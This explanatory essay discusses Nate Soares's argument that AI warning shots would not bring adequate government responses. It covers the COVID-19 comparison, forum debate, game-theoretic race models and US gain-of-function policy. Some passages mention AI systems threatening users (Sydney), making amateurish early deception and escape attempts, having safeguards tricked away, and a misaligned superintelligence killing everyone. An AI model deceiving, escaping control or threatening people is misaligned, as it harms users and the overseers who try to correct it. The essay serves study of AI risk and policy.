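# Nate Soares's argument that AI warning shots would not change much

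## What Soares argued and why he chose COVID-19 as the test

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. On October 6, 2022, he published a short post titled *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* on the forum LessWrong, under the username So8res. He argued that an alarming AI accident would probably not lead governments to handle AI well, because the COVID-19 pandemic had not led them to handle risky virus research well.

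Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, fear that AI companies will build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Soares explained the worry on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, get behavior that nobody asked for, and have very little ability to make the systems care about good things. Researchers call an AI's pursuit of aims that its makers and users did not intend misalignment. It may do little harm in a weak system, but Soares and Yudkowsky believe that in a superintelligence it would kill everyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports that Yudkowsky expects humanity won't invent techniques that could prevent this.

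Some people who share the worry hope for a warning shot, an event that makes a much larger future danger from AI visible without itself being that catastrophe. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a LessWrong essay, lists AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as candidates, and counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action follows. Whether an event is a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. A commenter on the forum post *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quoted the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person can see a warning where another sees a minor, easily patched bug.

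Soares argues in his post that the response to an AI warning shot would not be enough. An adequate response here means action that substantially lowers the risk of the larger catastrophe, and governments can do a good deal after an accident and still fall far short of that. Other pessimists about warning shots may mean that none will come, or that one would bring no response.

### The 2022 argument

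Soares judges governments by how they handle gain-of-function research, laboratory work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it.

1. In early 2021 he advised effective altruists (EAs), members of a movement concerned with doing the most good, to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risk. He told them that policy after COVID-19 was a practice run for AI.
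2. A ban on gain-of-function research ought to be far easier to win than coordination on AI research. Public money often pays for the laboratories, and the only force behind the research, as he puts it, is half a dozen researchers who find it cool and possibly helpful. Behind AI stand enormous commercial interests, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is murkier and more abstract.
3. The EAs and others made a valiant effort and achieved "approximately nothing". No global ban was anywhere near, governments went on funding research that made matters worse, and they put no serious money into work that might help, such as vaccine infrastructure.
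4. If the world cannot coordinate on the easy problem after a pandemic that killed tens of millions and cost trillions of dollars, it will not coordinate on the much harder problem of AI after a warning shot.

COVID-19 suits this argument because conditions favored a successful government response. The disaster had already happened, everyone had lived through it, and gain-of-function research, the activity to restrict, was small and had few defenders. Soares allows that specialists in biological risk might name better targets than a gain-of-function ban, but says that governments had achieved no equivalent of those either. His inference requires that AI is the harder problem and that a government that fails at an easier problem is likely to fail at a harder one. He argues for the first premise but more or less assumes the second, which several commenters attacked.

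Another commenter objected that governments officially regarded the virus as a natural spillover from animals, so they did not see it as a warning shot about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses as well as engineered ones. He added that the step from "maybe a lab leak" to "a lab leak" is much smaller than the step from an accident with an early AI system to the danger of a misaligned superintelligence, and that a government that cannot take the small step is even less likely to take the large one.

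### His answers to two hopes

Soares considers two reasons for continuing to hope. One is that the government actions needed to make AI go well may be neither large nor precise. He guesses that supporters of this view might expect AI to go well by default, provided governments do not break up a company that is about to solve alignment. Or they might think everything depends on keeping authoritarian regimes from building it first, which governments may be good at. He says that he does not really understand the view and doubts that he could state it in a way its supporters would accept, so he leaves it largely unrebutted.

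The other hope is that EAs will gain influence as they become more senior. They had been trying to influence pandemic policy for only a few years and were junior voices among many. In twenty years they would hold higher posts, and governments might then listen to them about pandemics or about AI. This assumes that their advice on AI will not be needed sooner. If the hope is right, the failure after COVID-19 reflects the advisers' inexperience and is weak evidence about what governments can do. Soares has "some sympathy" for this view, but he doubts that sane advisers have much real impact, and he wishes the view could be put to a test as decisive as COVID-19. He asks anyone who thinks that government support is necessary, and that a warning shot will produce it, to explain why the voices of reason should be so much louder and more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. He is as suspicious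 of such explanations as he would be of anyone who is sure that their own party will soon win power and enact its program.

Soares makes narrow but important concessions. He grants that the seniority hypothesis remains untested and that someone can defend the position that AI never needed government support. He also qualifies his claim in the title with "probably" and "much".

Soares never specifies what would count as an adequate response. He writes of governments behaving "sanely", "appropriately" or "more reasonably", and his closest thing to a benchmark is a global ban on gain-of-function research or something of similar scale. He also attaches no probability to his conclusion. So if a country responded to an AI accident with, say, a law on reporting incidents, that would neither refute his argument nor clearly confirm it.

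### The law of continued failure

At the end of the post, Soares refers readers to Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure", which comes from the 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The essay's main thesis is that no sign before AGI arrives will be so clear that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that it is time to act. The law instead concerns what happens after a warning arrives.

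Yudkowsky illustrates this with a country that protects every bank account and credit application with an unencrypted nine-digit number. He writes that such a country is not competent enough to correct course after a leak exposes a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to react well to the leak would have been competent enough to avoid the mistake. He allows that a shock may be enough to fix a system that already does most of the important things right and fails in only one or two steps, but says it will not fix one that fails massively and obviously.

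Yudkowsky argues that people who make many mistakes at once don't know which of their beliefs are wrong. A fright therefore gives them a motive to do better, but they still don't know what to change. He notes that paying people reduces overconfidence and political bias in experiments but doesn't eliminate them, and that those experiments use clear and immediate rewards. He adds that people who could respond competently to a future sign have probably already imagined it and begun to act. His argument is a rule of thumb, supported by an illustration and a mechanism but not by a count of how often institutions did or did not reform after a disaster.

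*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a MIRI dialogue, puts the same idea in terms of odds. It shows that the same improvement adds almost nothing to the chance of success when success is remote, and much more when it is within reach. A security expert in the dialogue considers a badly led software project with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 against success. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0 percent. Where the fundamentals imply a 15 percent chance, the expert says, it makes sense to look for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent. A fivefold improvement there would change the odds from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, raising the chance of success to about 47 percent.

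In 2022 the LessWrong user lc argued, in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, that a disaster plainly traceable to an AI company would bring heavy regulation. Bensinger applied this way of thinking in his answer, saying that a warning shot might lengthen or shorten the time until AGI, and that nobody knows which. He was more confident that it would not move civilization from failing massively at alignment to handling it reasonably well. If a shot did make that difference, he wrote, it would be because "we were already very close to a success trajectory". In the exchange, lc agreed with that statement. They disagreed about whether governments would clamp down, but hardly at all about whether a clampdown would be enough.

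Bensinger argues that a good outcome requires people to get many things right at once, and a shock changes at most one of them, the level of fear. Hasty rules may also restrict the more careful developers but not the reckless ones, or establish bad policy before anyone understands the problem. A disaster might even persuade governments that AI is powerful and worth more investment. The disaster he could imagine helping is a purely accidental one involving a narrow AI system 20 to 40 years before AGI, early enough for serious technical people to get used to discussing the danger openly.

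Elsewhere he estimated the odds, though he strongly warned that his numbers were unstable guesses. Assuming AGI would arrive in 2050 with a 1 percent chance of going well, he gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85 percent chance of having no major effect, a 12 percent chance of making things a lot worse and a 3 percent chance of making them a lot better. He used "warning shot" for any event in which people perceive AI to have caused very great destruction, whether or not it points to the larger danger. This definition is looser than the usual one, which makes his pessimism easier to defend.

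### The 2025 restatement

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025, in the online material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Will there be warning shots?*, they answer "Maybe" and add that people who want to make use of such events must prepare now.

The main addition to the 2022 argument is that a survivable disaster will almost necessarily come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, because a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not bungle the attempt and leave survivors time to react. People can then draw the wrong lesson from the disaster. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first tricked the AI into dropping its safeguards,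 they might say that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick. Soares and Yudkowsky also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so they don't expect an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet.

Soares and Yudkowsky also describe what it takes to learn from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. This is Bensinger's condition applied to engineering, since NASA was already close to having a working rocket. When AI developers see strange behavior, by contrast, they retrain the system until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Soares and Yudkowsky compare them to alchemists who watch colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury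 is poisoning them.

The authors return to COVID-19 and explain why its origin does not matter to their case. They think even a remote chance that laboratory work had caused millions of deaths should have been enough to ban the riskiest research, which few people do and which has brought little benefit. As of August 2025, they judged that such research continued "largely unfettered" worldwide, though they noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

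Soares and Yudkowsky leave more room for a strong response than the 2022 post did, because they argue that a disaster helps people carry out plans they already had. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little or nothing to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might likewise use a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence, provided that people in governments around the world were ready beforehand.

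### Asking governments for a ban

The two men also want that plan to be a ban. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports that Yudkowsky considers anything short of a binding worldwide shutdown meaningless. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed international agreement lists fifteen articles. They would require monitoring of any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations and prohibit any above 10<sup>24</sup>. It is odd to ask this of institutions that Soares says could not stop half a dozen virologists.

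Part of the oddity disappears because the proposals state what governments would have to do, without predicting that they will do it. Soares and Yudkowsky offer *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for governments to use "if they recognized the dangers". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) concedes that the political will does not yet exist. The book and the treaty drafts can also count as an attempt at the task Soares set his opponents in 2022, since they are meant to make the voices of reason louder before any disaster. It is consistent to try to persuade governments without a shock while doubting that a shock would make them competent.

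The 2022 inference applies to more than shocks, however. If governments' failure on an easy problem shows that they will fail on a hard one, it is as much a reason to doubt that patient persuasion could produce a treaty as to doubt that panic could. To keep hoping for a treaty, Soares and Yudkowsky have to suppose that governments failed because they lacked understanding. They say something like this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, where they argue that states would have much less reason to break a ban if most of the world saw superintelligence as suicide. But then governments may have failed after COVID-19 because few officials understood the danger of gain-of-function research, which makes that failure weaker evidence about how they would respond to a danger they might come to understand.

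Yudkowsky has since moved further in this direction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he describes politicians who extended a proposed national ban on new datacenters to cover chip exports, plausibly because of his criticism. He says politicians are in some cases much more sensible than he once believed. He also cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, as proof that "it can be done". States wanted those weapons far more than anyone wants gain-of-function research. If governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, their failure after COVID-19 to restrict gain-of-function research, an easier task, does not settle what they will do about AI.

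## Whether failure on pandemics predicts failure on AI

Yudkowsky's nuclear example supports an objection that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised in 2022 in the comments on Soares's post. Kokotajlo wrote that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder. Governments are big, diverse and "crazy", so the tasks they succeed at aren't always the easier ones. He called this the only viable counterargument he had heard, and said it left him with perhaps a 10 percent hope that governments would behave sanely about AGI, especially with the help of warning shots.

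He asked for examples of governments handling a problem harder than COVID-19 well, and other commenters offered the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. Commenter Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". That rule gives the optimists little support, since a great many people want AI.

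### How much one failure counts

Two LessWrong users, Vaniver and Mau, argued over what the pandemic failure proves. Vaniver pointed out that the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research in 2014 and later let the moratorium lapse. A 2021 Senate bill would have made the moratorium permanent and cut off federal money to any institution doing such work, but it stalled. Vaniver thought this proposal was far less "crazy" than the AI policies needed for survival.

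Mau complained that people misjudge which policies are easy. Vaniver accepted this as a point of logic, since a government that fails at an easy task won't necessarily fail at a hard one, but held that the first failure still makes the second more likely. Mau agreed that it was "some evidence", but said this was a much weaker claim than that policy probably can't deliver what is needed.

So they ended up disagreeing only about how much the failure after COVID-19 should lower one's estimate that governments could respond adequately to an AI warning shot. As an invented example, suppose someone puts that estimate at 30 percent before considering COVID-19, and that governments without the ability would mishandle gain-of-function research 90 percent of the time. If governments with the ability would still mishandle it half the time, the failure lowers the estimate from 30 to 19 percent. If they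 would mishandle it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 5 percent.

Soares needs something like the larger drop, which follows only if competence in one field is closely correlated with competence in another. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought governments do have a "general factor of sanity" but that each government also varies tremendously from task to task. Michael Townsend, another commenter, suspected that competence in a given field is fairly arbitrary, and proposed studying what makes governments competent instead of looking for the problem most similar to AI. We can't tell from a single pandemic who is right, because measuring a correlation takes several cases.

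### Chan's reasons for hope

Chan broadly agreed with Soares but gave four reasons why AI might go better than pandemics. He gave most weight to the point that EAs were spending far more money and time on AI policy than on biological risk, and that even their biosecurity specialists mostly weren't working on gain-of-function research. If so, the "valiant effort" Soares describes may have been fairly small, and its failure would be weaker evidence about AI. Vaniver replied that if EAs judged such an obviously good policy on gain-of-function research not worth pursuing, that is a bad sign for the much harder policies AI would need.

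Chan also noted that governments might take some useful actions anyway, because they already know how. The United States was already funding computing, restricting exports to China and considering whether to break up large technology companies, and other countries tend to adopt the European Union's internet rules. Mau added that a few countries control critical steps in making advanced chips, so their governments could shape AI development everywhere for a time without global agreement. This is a decent answer to Soares, who was puzzled about how modest government action could be enough.

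Another commenter, ChristianKl, objected that breaking up the companies would be the opposite of what is needed, since more competitors means more racing. Chan replied that the AI policy people he had spoken to were split on this. He had also heard academics defend harsh regulation by arguing that today's companies are unusually good at AI research, that investors would leave if they stopped expecting outsized profits, and that China exerts no real pressure. He didn't find this very plausible, and wrote that the US government believes China is a threat even if it isn't one.

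His next reason was that officials take AI more seriously than COVID-19, because they see it as a matter of national security and it is less politicized. The commenter quanticle doubted that this helps, arguing that US officials who spoke of AI safety mostly meant things like biased datasets, and that they regarded a catastrophe as an acceptable risk of staying ahead of China. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, cited the atomic bomb as a precedent, since Western governments hurried to build one once physicists had persuaded them it was possible.

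Finally, Chan expected EAs to get better at influencing governments, as California's pro-housing campaigners had over about ten years. This is close to the seniority hypothesis that Soares had discussed, but Chan put more weight on learning what works than on reaching high office. He said he would consider this route "basically unviable" if the current efforts were the best EAs could manage.

Chan makes a fair case that governments will do something about AI. He gives less reason to think they will do the right thing, and Soares predicts that their action will be inadequate. The clearest example is concern about national security, which makes a government more likely to act but perhaps also more likely to race other countries to develop AI.

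### Companies as the ones who respond

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, thought Soares was looking at the wrong institutions. Hubinger wasn't sure warning shots would ever occur, but his main hope for them had always been that they would change the behavior of AI companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah expected a warning shot to show that the danger is real, bring more people into alignment research, and make it easier to get companies to adopt specific safety techniques. He agreed that a warning shot would not substitute for such techniques.

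COVID-19 is weak evidence against this hope because it tested governments, not AI developers. Soares has other arguments that do apply to developers. The commercial pressure he describes falls first on companies. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky also argue that developers have an incentive to play down alarming evidence "even in their own minds". They therefore expect that experts will never agree on what any single observation means.

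### Two estimates from the comments

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a future that was otherwise headed for doom into a flourishing one. He multiplied four rough guesses:

- a 75 percent chance that at least one warning shot happens
- a 50 percent chance that the alignment community and EAs have a good plan for reacting to it
- a 35 percent chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
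- a 5 percent chance that the plan, once carried out, tips the balance.

The product is 0.66 percent, which Lifland considered pretty high for a single way to make a difference to AI risk. He thought a lack of plans was a bigger obstacle than a lack of influence, and that a warning shot would not have to resemble the alignment community's worst fears as long as it frightened people and a plan was ready. The result depends heavily on the last guess, which he called gut-level. If that guess were 20 percent instead of 5, the product would be 2.6 percent.

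Thomas Larsen, an alignment researcher, put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 percent. If one happened, he saw about an 80 percent chance that civilization would put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about advancing AI. If it did, he saw about a 70 percent chance that this would be enough to produce an aligned AGI in time. Multiplied together, these estimates give a less than 5.6 percent chance that all three happen. Larsen mostly agreed with Soares about governments, but he settled on 80 percent because he believed AI researchers matter more than governments and are easier to persuade.

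The two totals aren't comparable, because Lifland assumes doom without a warning shot and counts only the cases where the shot prevents it, while Larsen also counts cases that would have turned out fine without one. Soares's claim concerns what happens after a shot, so it makes more sense to leave out the chance that one occurs. Lifland's remaining guesses multiply to about 0.9 percent and Larsen's to 56 percent, although Larsen thought a shot was less likely than Lifland did.

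Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged the 80 percent and offered to bet against it, though he noted that bets about doomsday are awkward to settle. He also disputed Larsen's claim that OpenAI had about 30 researchers working on alignment and 100 on capabilities, saying he didn't know of 30 people there working on "making AI not kill everyone". Habryka didn't give his own probability, but replacing the 80 percent with 20 percent would bring Larsen's total below 1.4 percent.

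A commenter called NickGabs distinguished between any government response and an adequate one, giving a 20 percent chance that governments would act to reduce existential risk from AI and perhaps a 5 to 10 percent chance that the action would be effective enough to matter. These estimates are also guesses, but they fit Soares's claim more closely than either of the longer calculations.

### When the danger falls on everyone

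Some economists have since used game theory to ask whether competitors would slow down if they came to believe that AI was more dangerous. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. Tan, who works in finance, first posted the paper in 2025. In his model two players race to deploy AGI. The one who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the AGI turns out to be safe, which has probability π. The follower gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. If the AGI is not safe, both players suffer the same damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

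- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to lead, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the follower gets nothing and the AGI has a 60 percent chance of being safe.

| | Damage of 200 | Damage of 1,000 |
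|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 | 60 − 400 − 10 = −350 |
| Follower's payoff | −80 | −400 |
| Advantage of leading | 50 | 50 |
| Advantage of leading if the rival's AGI has only a 50 percent chance of being safe | 70 | 150 |

Both players expect to lose by deploying, but both still prefer to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". It runs from about 17 to 150 when the damage is 200, and from about 17 to 683 when the damage is 1,000. A warning shot that persuades both sides that a catastrophe would be five times worse therefore does not slow them. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for general readers, applies it to Washington and Beijing, which both know that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

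The last row of the table gives the case in which a warning shot speeds up the race. If each side believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, each has a further reason to lead, which is to stop the rival from causing the disaster. Players who fear a larger disaster therefore have a stronger incentive to hurry.

Tan assumes that a warning shot raises the players' estimate of the size of the damage, D, but not of its probability, and his result applies only to that case. If a warning shot instead convinced them that AGI was much less likely to be safe, the expected prize would shrink. If each player's AGI had only a 5 percent chance of being safe, the expected prize in the example would be 5, less than the cost of 10, and neither player would want to lead. Beliefs would have to change a lot for that to happen, but an accident might well move them in this direction.

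Tan also allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs. They might require a developer to post a large deposit and forfeit it for deploying AGI without a safety certificate, though he concedes nobody could post enough to cover global ruin. They might instead guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 47 percent in the first column of the example. Both remedies need capable governments, so the model depends on the competence that Soares doubts.

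### When restraint can hold

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss, c.

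Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 percent. If both countries hold back, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76 minus c. If c is 10, it expects 66 and prefers to accelerate. If c is 30, it expects 46 and prefers to hold back, provided that its rival does too. In general, mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 30 would make a stable agreement possible.

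It would not guarantee one. If the rival is accelerating and c is 30, a country gets 30 by accelerating too and 14 by holding back. If c is 10, it gets 50 or 34. Accelerating is better by 16 in both cases, because the country loses c whatever it does. Tan found this effect, and it appears in the more hopeful model whenever a country assumes its rival will accelerate.

The two models differ on that assumption. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already underway. Abraham and colleagues instead let both countries decide whether to race, and stress that each needs a way to verify what the other is doing, which fear alone won't provide. They also mention that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and reduce the advantage of being first, though their model doesn't include this.

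According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, a mutual pause is stable only if the probability of doom is high enough. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. In the ninefold case, a warning shot that raised both sides' estimates from 5 to 15 percent would make a pause stable. The post adds that verification and assurance are the hard part, and makes no claim about whether politics would allow an agreement.

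*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A higher risk of disaster, faster safety research, and more patient firms all favor slowing down. One firm can pause and count on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, which Tan's model leaves out. But both firms racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research is very fast.

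None of this refutes Soares, but it does mean that a warning shot that only makes both sides more afraid is not enough if each is still convinced that the other won't stop.

### Recognizing a warning shot

All of these models assume that the players learn the right lesson from the event. Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, doubts that they would. In Gwern's narrower sense of the term, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, so people can always take it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Gwern therefore calls a warning shot a conclusion rather than an observation, since people have to interpret the event as a warning. Someone who promises to worry once a warning shot arrives hasn't specified which event would convince them.

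Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. It couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny, and Microsoft patched the behavior without fixing its cause. An AI's early attempts at deception will usually look this amateurish. Engineers call the wider pattern normalization of deviance. People get used to small failures that have no consequences, until several combine in a large accident. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the same pattern in AI escape attempts, with each slightly more competent than the last and none considered news.

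The argument is strongest for near misses and weaker for an accident that kills thousands of people, which would be harder to dismiss. Even then, people may disagree about the cause. Habryka expected them to blame something like an evil company boss and draw no lesson about AI in general. Fabian Schimpf, who had raised the point about COVID-19's official origin, hoped that governments struggle mainly to see problems rather than to act on them. If he is right, the quality of the warning matters a great deal.

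In 2026 MIRI published a list of criteria that a successful warning shot would have to meet:

- **Likely:** the event has to be plausible given what we know now.
- **Timely:** it has to come while people can still prevent the larger catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it has to make a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it has to happen quickly enough that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- **Unexpected:** it has to surprise people enough that they reconsider their beliefs.
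- **Attribution:** people have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not AI really did.
- **Backlash:** it has to turn people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI for defense.
- **Response availability:** a worked-out policy has to be ready, with well-placed people to promote it.

A pandemic that someone created with AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But investigators might never establish that a person made the virus, let alone that AI helped, and governments would probably turn to AI for vaccines and monitoring. The pandemic might also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it. The origin of COVID-19 is also unsettled, which makes the response to it weaker evidence that governments are incompetent, but the origin of a pandemic created with AI could easily be just as unclear.

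## What past disasters show about government responses

Soares wrote in October 2022, less than three years after COVID-19 emerged, that reformers had achieved "approximately nothing" on pandemic policy. The United States has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function research, so his description of his main example no longer seems quite accurate.

### Gain-of-function policy since 2014

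American officials first restricted this research well before the pandemic. In 2014, three years after an uproar over such experiments, the government paused funding for selected work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2022) explains that the pause gave officials time to decide how to reduce the risks. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paid for a study of a possible coronavirus leak from a laboratory. The researchers thought strict American safety rules made a leak quite unlikely, but warned that an escaped virus could start outbreaks in several countries. The pause ended in 2017, when the government issued guidance on weighing each project's risks against its benefits.

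A Senate bill to make the pause permanent stalled in 2021. In 2024 the government issued a new oversight policy, which still relied on review. The larger change came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a University of Maine summary of the resulting NIH notice, NIH ended its support for such work in countries of concern and countries with weak oversight, and suspended it everywhere else until a new policy was ready. The White House then missed its own deadline for that policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on it, told Reason magazine (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

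The new rules finally arrived on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bans federal funding for any experiment that could do serious harm to society and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might meet both conditions, an independent body has to review it before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH director Bhattacharya announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and called it the first explicit prohibition of this research.

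The ban covers only federally funded research. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. It encourages other countries to stop but has no agreement with them. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance on how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept suspect projects on hold until NIH had issued its guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, showed researchers still waiting for it.

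Some scientists think the ban is poorly targeted. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban would make the country less able to deal with infectious diseases (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). About half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict.

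The rules for synthetic DNA have a similar gap. Under NIH guidance from November 2026, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress has not yet extended screening to other buyers.

The government restricted gain-of-function research mostly by withdrawing its own funding, which it can't do to AI companies that rely on private investment. A later president could also reverse the ban without Congress's approval, much as officials lifted the earlier pause in 2017.

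### Money and a treaty

Governments also had the chance to prepare for the next pandemic, whatever its source. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included about $30 billion for this. The plan was later cut down to the Inflation Reduction Act, which left out the money and became law two months before Soares published his post. Supporters of the funding had enough access to get it proposed, but apparently too little public backing to protect it from competing demands.

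Governments did more internationally. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, describes the World Health Organization (WHO)'s Pandemic Agreement of 2025 as the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. The agreement provides for countries to share dangerous pathogens quickly, so that scientists can start on vaccines, and to share the resulting medical resources fairly. Negotiations took more than three years, and in 2025 the members had still not settled how countries would share pathogens. The United States stayed out, and the WHO got no direct power to enforce the terms. Governments also revised the International Health Regulations in 2024.

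In October 2022, "approximately nothing" was a harsh but fair description of what the United States had done about gain-of-function research since the pandemic. It is no longer accurate, mainly because of the funding ban. Soares had complained specifically that the government kept funding research that made matters worse. The treaty matters less because its main provisions deal with responding to outbreaks. Soares is still right that there is no global ban, and it isn't clear that the EAs he was advising did much to bring about the American one.

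The delay also supports Soares's argument. More than five years passed between the start of the pandemic and Trump's order, and another fourteen months between the order and the policy. A government that responded this slowly to an AI accident might well act too late if AI development continued in the meantime.

### Whether COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories

In the comments on Soares's post, Fabian Schimpf objected that officials saw COVID-19 as a natural outbreak. He added that smallpox and Ebola could also have started a discussion about risky research but hadn't. Bensinger thought this made matters worse, because it meant that governments had missed several warnings about an easy problem. Schimpf answered that how hard a problem is makes little difference if governments don't know they face it.

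Another commenter, Roko, expected significant action if someone found strong technical evidence of a laboratory leak. A skeptic replied that China would not release the necessary data and that most people would judge any finding by their politics.

American officials imposed the later ban while the origin of the virus was still in dispute, so a government can act on a suspicion. That weakens the excuse Schimpf offered for them. Bensinger had said that a government unable to take the small step about laboratories was even less likely to take the large one about superintelligence. The United States did eventually take the small step, but whether it could take the large one remains unknown.

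### Accidents with someone to blame

Four months before Soares's post, lc criticized the comparison with COVID-19 in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (June 14, 2022), arguing that people treat a pandemic as a natural event and see only boring institutional failures in it. An industrial accident, lc argues, gives the public, the press and politicians somebody to punish.

A reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, partly melted down on March 28, 1979. It released a negligible amount of radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people fled. The Option Space recounts that utilities canceled many planned reactors over the next few years, and that regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. Regulators also demanded better operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare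 their performance. lc reasons that if an accident that killed nobody could have these effects on nuclear power, millions of deaths traceable to Google or Facebook would nearly shut down AI research.

Nuclear regulation is good evidence that governments sometimes respond very strongly to disasters. The commenters were less sure that the response would be well directed. One noted that the regulations restricted civilian power but not nuclear weapons, and imagined an AI accident after which the public could no longer buy powerful chips while the big laboratories carried on. Another expected Congress to write rules that made sense to Congress, and perhaps to outlaw promising safety work by mistake. A third pointed out that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without anyone else's help, but can't prevent pandemics that way. Countries would also need each other's help to prevent a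 disaster from superintelligence, if Soares is right that it would kill everyone wherever it was built.

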